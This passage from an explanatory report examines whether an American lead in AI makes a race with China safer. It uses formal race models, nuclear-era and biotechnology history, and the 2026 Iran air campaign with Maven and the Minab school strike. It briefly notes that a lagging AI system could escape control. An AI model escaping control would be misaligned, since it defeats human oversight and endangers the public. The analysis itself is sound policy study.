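The rival has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, because safety raises its own chance of success. It therefore chooses:

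*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With enmity of 1 and a lead of just 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. These figures illustrate how the lead and enmity affect risk in the model and are not forecasts. No government would knowingly accept a 60% chance of disaster, and nobody knows how to measure a real lead on this scale.

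This result is the strongest argument for widening a lead. The leader puts every increase in *D* into safety until it can take every precaution. An evenly matched race is the worst case, as Amodei feared.

But the formula depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy can therefore widen a lead and still increase the danger, as in the security dilemma. Suppose that restrictions on a rival raise the lead, *D*, from 0.4 to 0.5, but worsen relations so much that enmity, *e*, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Safety falls from 0.8 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to about 38%. Widening the lead by a quarter, as here, reduces the risk only if enmity rises by less than a quarter.

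### What if a bigger margin is worth more?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow win is as good as an easy one, so the leader uses its entire lead to take safety precautions.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted that within a decade at most, the economies of leading countries would far outgrow those of countries behind them, and that robot factories would give the leaders enough weapons to dominate militarily. If that is right, any increase in a country's lead is valuable, and the country has a reason to save some of that lead.

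A small change to the model shows what follows. The change is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Set enmity at 1 and let the rival take no precautions at all. It has nothing to lose by this, since it regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster. The leader then finishes ahead by *D* − *s*. Let its prize grow with that margin:

prize = 1 + *k*(*D* − *s*)

Here *k* measures how much extra margin is worth. The leader gets the prize only if its system works, so its expected gain is:

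*s* × [1 + *k*(*D* − *s*)]

The leader's expected gain is largest when *s* = *D*/2 + 1/(2*k*), provided that *k* is greater than 1/*D*. For smaller values of *k*, the leader still spends its whole lead on safety. With *D* = 0.4 and *k* = 5, the leader's best level of safety is 0.3. Compared with spending the whole lead on safety, this raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 70%. The leader accepts the extra risk because its expected gain rises from 0.40 to 0.45.

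The table compares the chance of disaster for leads of different sizes, with enmity at 1 throughout:

| Lead (*D*) | Original model | Prize grows with margin (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 40% |

Widening the lead still reduces the danger, but only half as fast once the lead exceeds 0.2. Even if *k* were very large, the leader would spend about half its lead on safety. So the argument that a lead gives time for safety still holds after the change, but in a weaker form.

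Some people argue that the United States must stay ahead because a large lead would be decisive, and others that it must stay ahead to have time to be careful. These arguments are in tension, because the more decisive each extra month is, the less willing a government will be to spend that month on safety. A company may value the lead less than its government does, and the two will then disagree about how much of it to spend on safety, even if they agree about the risks.

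### Luck, spying and dangerous followers

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the faster team always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the slower side a chance as well. In their model, the odds of winning depend on the difference in speed and on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness:

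chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × A's advantage in speed))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. If A is faster by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 62% when *m* is 5 and more than 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's choice approaches the *D*/*e* rule.

A race is usually more dangerous when a small lead decides who wins. States then have much more reason to cut corners than they do when luck plays a large part, because with luck involved, cutting corners only slightly improves their chance of winning. States act on what they believe about the race, so officials who tell the public that a few months will settle the future of AI may encourage recklessness, whether or not they are right.

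The two models also differ on whether it helps to know how far a rival has got, which is a large part of what intelligence agencies try to find out. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge tends to make a race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, and a 33% chance if each knows only its own. The chance rises to 42% if each also knows the other's, because teams that discover they are close will take fewer safety precautions.

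Emery-Xu and colleagues found that full knowledge can also calm a race, since states that discover they are far apart compete less. In their model, this benefit outweighs the danger unless the race is highly decisive. They cite the American build-up during the supposed missile gap of the 1950s as an example of how ignorance can fuel a race. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better intelligence might have slowed that build-up, but it would probably do less to slow a race between countries that really are only months apart.

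Their model also covers accidents by the losing side, which Armstrong and colleagues left out. This matters because an AI system does not need to be the best in the world to escape control or help someone attack a power grid. Suppose the leader's precautions count for three quarters of overall safety and the follower's for one quarter. In the example with *D* = 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is zero. Overall safety is then 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70% even if neither side changes its behaviour. Both would probably become less careful, though, because each would bear the full burden of its own precautions but get only part of the benefit.

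In some races a wider gap is more dangerous than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. But a capable follower in a very hostile race will take the risk while it is behind. If it catches up, it can compete without taking such large risks, and the danger to both sides falls.

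China's developers are capable, so the level of hostility matters a great deal. Kyle Chan has testified that Chinese policymakers care more about applying AI than about reaching artificial general intelligence, which suggests they may not yet feel desperate enough to gamble. American policies that convinced them they were about to lose everything could change that.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because states that have been avoiding the riskiest version of a technology may decide to use it once it is somewhat safer. A government could use part of its lead to develop better safeguards, then cite them to justify faster deployment.

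A leader could also share some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees to give up a different kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that such a bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

### What the models leave out

The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model has a single finish line. Real AI development has so far been a series of releases, and a country that loses the lead can regain it with the next release, so each one is probably less decisive than the model implies. That would change if AI sped up AI research so much that one side's lead became permanent, which is why people who expect this tend to feel the most urgency.

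The model also fixes the size of the lead before the race starts, so neither side can copy the other. In reality, Chinese developers learn from American AI models, so a slowdown in the United States might slow them too. The newsletter essay *America First* suggested that American companies could therefore coordinate on pacing and still keep their lead, though its author called the idea speculation. If American developers slowed by six weeks and Chinese developers lost three as a result, the lead would shrink by only three weeks, half as much as the model assumes.

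In these models, each side is a single decision-maker that knows how dangerous the technology is. But American companies and agencies disagree about the danger and about the value of staying ahead. An official who thinks a rushed AI system is almost certainly safe will see no reason to give up any of even a large lead for precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also limits the follower to taking more risks or accepting defeat. The follower cannot steal the leader's model weights, sabotage its data centres or start a war before it is too late. Adding those options would weaken the case for widening a lead, especially for very large leads, which are the safest in the model but give a frightened rival the strongest reason to attack.

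## What did governments do with earlier technological leads?

In the twentieth century, governments that led in a dangerous technology usually kept developing it. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear lead, though some Americans proposed doing so, and the lead gave the country less bargaining power than its leaders had hoped. Scientists sometimes held back their own work, but they rarely changed a government's mind once officials believed a rival was working on the same weapon.

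### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted in September 1944 that another country could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the lead might last 20. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

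For most of those four years the arsenal was tiny. The two published counts disagree:

| Year | Department of Energy (1993) | Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Few Americans knew even roughly how many atomic bombs their country had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the law on atomic energy. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. As with AI, the lead in the laboratory was much larger than the lead in the field. The early bombs weighed about five tons, and crews needed a couple of days to assemble them by hand. Factories began to mass-produce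 a bomb only in March 1949, five months before the American monopoly ended.

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Public calls for preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger, became louder after the Soviet test. In a speech in August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". President Harry Truman's administration disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Van Evera's account of closing windows would predict that such talk would grow as the advantage shrank, but Truman's government did not act on it.

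Officials had moral objections to preventive war and also doubted that it would work. In May 1949 a group of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe.

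The United States also won few concessions with its atomic monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although none of them could carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for ten more months, until an American and British airlift had made it pointless. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting at the airlift or advancing further west, but nobody can show what he would have done without it. He also had good reason to hide any fear of the bomb, because showing it would have invited more pressure.

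### The Baruch Plan

American scientists and some officials wanted to trade the atomic monopoly for international control before the monopoly ended. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought secrecy would only encourage the Soviets to build their own bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the State Department's second-ranking official, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, wrote most of the committee's report.

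The authority would have owned the world's uranium and thorium mines, overseen all nuclear research and production plants, licensed peaceful uses and inspected countries for hidden weapons work. It would also have done its own advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new threat. The scheme relied on control of materials, since a country without uranium could not build a bomb however much it knew. Geologists later found that uranium was much more common than the committee had believed.

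Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, made the proposal tougher. When he presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which no country could veto. The United States would start to destroy its bombs only once the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban afterwards.

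Each side wanted the other to take the first risky step. American troops were leaving Europe, so Washington did not want to give up the bomb while the Soviets might be building one in secret. Moscow did not want foreign inspectors on its territory while only the Americans had the bomb, and it expected to lose most votes at the United Nations if it gave up its veto. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

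A softer plan might not have done better. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously. It cites a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without interference. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, months before the talks. But Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in Acheson's version, and Oppenheimer thought that Washington shared the blame because it had relied on a United Nations forum instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. American officials never considered compromising on the sequence of steps, so nobody found out whether Stalin would have accepted a compromise.

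### The missile gap

By the late 1950s many Americans thought they had fallen behind the Soviet Union. The Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, reports that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

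American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast in February 1960. The table compares it with a separate Air Force forecast and with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

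The joint forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had seen the Soviets repeatedly test their first long-range missile and reasonably assumed that Moscow would deploy it in large numbers. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a better model. The first missile was huge and hard to handle, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

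Some evidence suggested that the Soviets did not have a large missile force. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by the summer of 1959 but counted only 25, so it concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no sign of such a workforce. But spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and analysts could not rule out a large force without searching everywhere the Soviets might have hidden one.

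The agencies' interests led them to different estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200, and the CIA predicted 400. The document containing these predictions had 36 dissenting footnotes. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Self-interest doesn't explain all of the error, though, because even the Army and Navy predicted more than twice the true figure.

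Political pressure made it hard to defend a low estimate of Soviet missile strength. When CIA director Allen Dulles told senators in January 1960 that the Soviet missile programme was moving at a measured pace, they demanded to know why the agency had changed the basis for its estimates. A year earlier, the defense secretary had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator John Kennedy was among those who attacked the administration over the missile gap, and he won the presidency that November.

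Better intelligence ended the argument. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, which included the true figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

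By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. One was Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. It received emergency priority in January 1958, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* reports that the Navy deployed it in 1960, three years ahead of schedule. The gap had favoured the United States by 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959.

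The corrected estimate slowed the build-up without reversing it. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted to buy 600 Minuteman missiles for protected silos, and the joint chiefs of staff wanted 300. McNamara recommended 100 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The Minuteman force still grew to 1,000 within a few years, and the total American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

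The true figures also changed Soviet behaviour. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The following year he sent missiles to Cuba. The September 1961 estimate helps explain why. It credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe from Soviet soil but could reach the United States only from much closer. Historians still disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to correct the imbalance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba.

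### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test also started a dispute inside the American government. The United States still had far more bombs, but some physicists, including Edward Teller, wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue it.

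On 30 October 1949 all eight members present at a meeting of the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. They thought large atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack, and they doubted the existing hydrogen bomb design would work. Six of them said the country should never build such a weapon, because it would kill civilians on a vast scale. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Washington to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. Most of the commissioners agreed with the committee, but the joint chiefs and Senator McMahon pressed Truman to go ahead.

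On 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he ordered the American work to continue. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion nine months later, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955.

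Truman was right that the Soviets would try to build a hydrogen bomb. Their physicists had been working on the problem since at least 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness. Even so, the United States did not necessarily have to hurry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that it could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up quickly, with a large stock of powerful atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime. Officials who ask only Truman's question, whether a rival can build the weapon, and not York's, how much a delay would harm their own country, will nearly always decide to build it.

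In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his influence on nuclear policy. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

A few physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. German chemists had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, so refugees from the Nazis had reason to fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In early 1939 one of them, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. The plan failed because the Americans then saw no point in withholding theirs.

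A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to accept sensitive papers but delay printing them, so that authors could still prove they had made a discovery first. Fermi withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. A German team tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed a programme that never had the resources to build a bomb.

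The lack of publications was also a clue to the American bomb project. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, searched a library for responses to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Stalin's government restarted uranium research that September, though the letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in 1941.

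Breit's scheme hid results from rivals, but they could infer from a whole field's silence that the results mattered. An AI company that stops publishing its methods, or keeps its best model for internal use, faces the same trade-off. The US government soon took over from the volunteers, made secrecy compulsory, and put most of the physicists to work on the bomb.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

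The nuclear powers once agreed to pause weapons tests. By 1958, radioactive fallout from the tests had alarmed people in many countries. President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers also thought that a halt would preserve an American advantage in warhead design for a few years, so this was a rare case in which the leading country had a selfish reason to pause. The Atomic Energy Commission and its weapons laboratories objected that the Soviets could cheat with small underground explosions.

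Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviets tested twice more in early November. After that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing, without signing a treaty. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

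At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It had prepared in secret for months and exploded a bomb the next day. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest in history at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed small underground tests within two weeks but was not ready for a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

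The pause had lasted 34 months, and American monitors could tell at once when it ended because large explosions are easy to detect. Preparations for a test are much easier to hide, so the side that planned to break the pause got a head start of several months. The United States still kept its overall lead. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued testing underground.

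### Asilomar and the Soviet biological programme

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, until they understood the risks, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including a few from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions and put off the most dangerous experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

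American biologists led the field of genetic engineering, but their government had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did not want to push them to develop any. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drugs enterprise and tried to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

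Soviet leaders had decided on the expansion before Berg's letter appeared, and the biologists held back only some experiments, most of them briefly, so the episode does not show that restraint helps a less scrupulous rival. It better shows the importance of verification. The 1972 treaty provided for no inspections, and many Soviet weapons scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

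On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told a technology conference in Washington that it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026) shows that he used the comparison to argue for speed. He said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. The CIA had often taken three years or more to buy a new technology and check its security, and it now aimed to complete most purchases within six months.

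The nuclear record partly supports that conclusion. Truman's decision fits it, because the Soviets were working on a hydrogen bomb. But during the supposed missile gap, the United States rushed to catch up with a rival that was behind, and the nuclear comparison could just as well support Acheson's plan for inspections.

One weakness of the analogy is that AI is in private hands, as *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* observed. Ratcliffe himself was speaking at an event held by Amazon's cloud business. Truman could overrule Oppenheimer's committee because the government owned the laboratories. AI developers own theirs, so they can halt their own work, like the biologists at Asilomar. Unlike those biologists, however, they have investors who expect a return and defence ministries that want the results.

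AI also develops much faster than nuclear weapons did. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the current American lead in AI models is about six months. The three months between the advisory committee's report and Truman's decision would use up half of that lead, and a halt as long as the test moratorium would last more than five times as long as the lead itself. Nuclear rivals could study a technology whose basic principles changed slowly, but developers update the leading AI models so often that an agreement written around one model's abilities could soon be out of date.

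AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons were, which may be the most important difference between the two technologies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet engineers still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium. A thief who had a model's weights would need only chips to run it. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but a country can rent them abroad, which was not possible with uranium for a bomb.

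## Does a lead in AI models become an advantage in war?

A better model helps an army only when it runs on the army's own networks, has good data and connects to weapons, and when officers know how far to trust it. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used AI to attack targets very quickly. That speed probably came less from having the best models than from satellites, missiles and nine years of work on one software platform. A lead in models could matter more if AI begins to design weapons, which is mostly what people who think such a lead would be decisive have in mind.

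### From a released model to a working force

The Pentagon can sometimes get access to a new model within days. In August 2026 an unnamed official said that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Other models have taken longer. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro spent several weeks in preview before its full launch on the platform in April, and ChatGPT needed months of security testing. This is probably because the Pentagon can update a service it has already approved much faster than it can approve a new supplier. The four-day figure measures access to the model, not its use in combat. Secret intelligence is kept on separate classified networks, where a model needs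 further approval.

Data can take far longer to fix. The military's official target database dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that at least two intelligence databases had never been linked to it, and that its automated replacement was years behind schedule. A better model cannot make up for outdated data if it never receives the newer information.

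Connecting AI to sensors and weapons has also taken years. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The software company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the addition of Anthropic's Claude to late 2024. Maven was then about seven years old, and the war was more than a year away. Maven has mainly relied on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

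Some weapons cannot use a model in a distant data centre, for example because an enemy is jamming their radio link. The Modern War Institute at West Point noted that some battlefield uses of AI will need computing power that commercial data centres do not supply. A lead in large models is worth less for these weapons because their hardware may be too small to run them.

Staff also need training and clear rules. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, only 80,000 people used it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, blamed confusion about where to find it and what the rules allowed, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The platform took six months to reach 1.5 million users, most of them doing administrative work. There seems to be no comparable figure for combat units, which have to practise with a system before they can depend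 on it.

Doctrine, the military's agreed way of fighting, determines who must check a model's output. American policy requires people to select every target, and a three-star commander usually approves the list after legal advisers have reviewed it. A new tool can speed up the earlier steps without giving these people more time. Such tools can also spread slowly through a large organisation. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reported that the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, had told every military branch to adopt Maven by September 2026, nine years after the project began.

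Commanders can trust a system too little or too much. In Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts identified 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. It may have improved since then. Commanders who hear only that the system is fast have no way to judge when to overrule it. If they also know figures like these, they can let Maven search widely and have people check what it finds.

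### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and they had struck more than 13,000 by the end of the first 38 days. That is about one target every minute and a half on the first day, and about 320 a day after that.

Maven speeds up work that used to pass through several offices. Analysts compiled a database of possible targets, planners turned it into a war plan, and operations staff wrote each unit's attack orders. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven put on one screen what commanders previously had to find in eight or nine systems. According to Klare, an officer can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance, and Maven suggests which unit should attack each one, by what route and with which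 weapons. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

Much of the work of choosing the 1,000 targets happened before the war, so the figure doesn't mean that someone chose a target every 90 seconds. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. Israel's military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Maven helped to rank these targets and supplied coordinates, but its speed probably mattered more later, when planners had to find moving targets or replace those already destroyed. Two people familiar with its use told the newspaper that Maven and Claude had sped up the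 campaign and reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

The extra speed did not win the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and fear kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can identify the next missile battery for a commander to hit, but it does not predict whether hitting another thousand targets will make a government give in.

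### The school in Minab

About an hour after the bombing began, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media gave higher totals. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the Minab strike and in a second strike, on the city of Lamerd (Keaten, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The US military denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike. In March a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible for the Minab strike, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

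The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had a play area by 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers later looked at the site several times without correcting its entry, so American commanders still had it listed as a military facility in 2026.

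People familiar with the strike have given three main explanations for it, the earliest of which was human error. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers had used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school.

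Another explanation is haste. Three people told CNN that the military's own targeting platform carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored those warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In September Bloomberg also pointed to too much trust in AI. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some staff had relied too heavily on its recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg connected that lapse to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

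All three explanations can be true. A wrong record made the school look like a military target, and staff who were in a hurry and trusted Maven were less likely to question it. Whether a slower process would have saved the children is less clear. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target for years after the analyst's warning. More time with the same database might have changed nothing, but checking the 2019 note or a recent photograph could have stopped the strike. The evidence is strongest for outdated records, because satellite images confirm how the site had changed, while the accounts of haste and misplaced trust still depend on anonymous sources.

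Reports differ most about what Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Albergotti described a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Neither account connects Claude to the entry for the school. Maven could have recommended the site from the database alone, without a language model. It is also unclear who approved the target and whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence behind it.

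Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought the company's principle had held because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) found the two statements hard to reconcile, since a company cannot confirm that a customer followed the rules without seeing how the customer uses its model. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Even if one did, human approval is a weak safeguard when the person and the software rely on the same wrong record.

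The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI can make mistakes more or less likely, depending on which features the military orders. It could help if the software compares the database with outside sources such as public maps, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore rarely get them.

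### Was the advantage a lead in models?

The United States had far better AI than Iran, but that doesn't mean its lead at the frontier changed the outcome. A simple test is to ask what would have changed if American forces had used a model six months older, or the best Chinese one.

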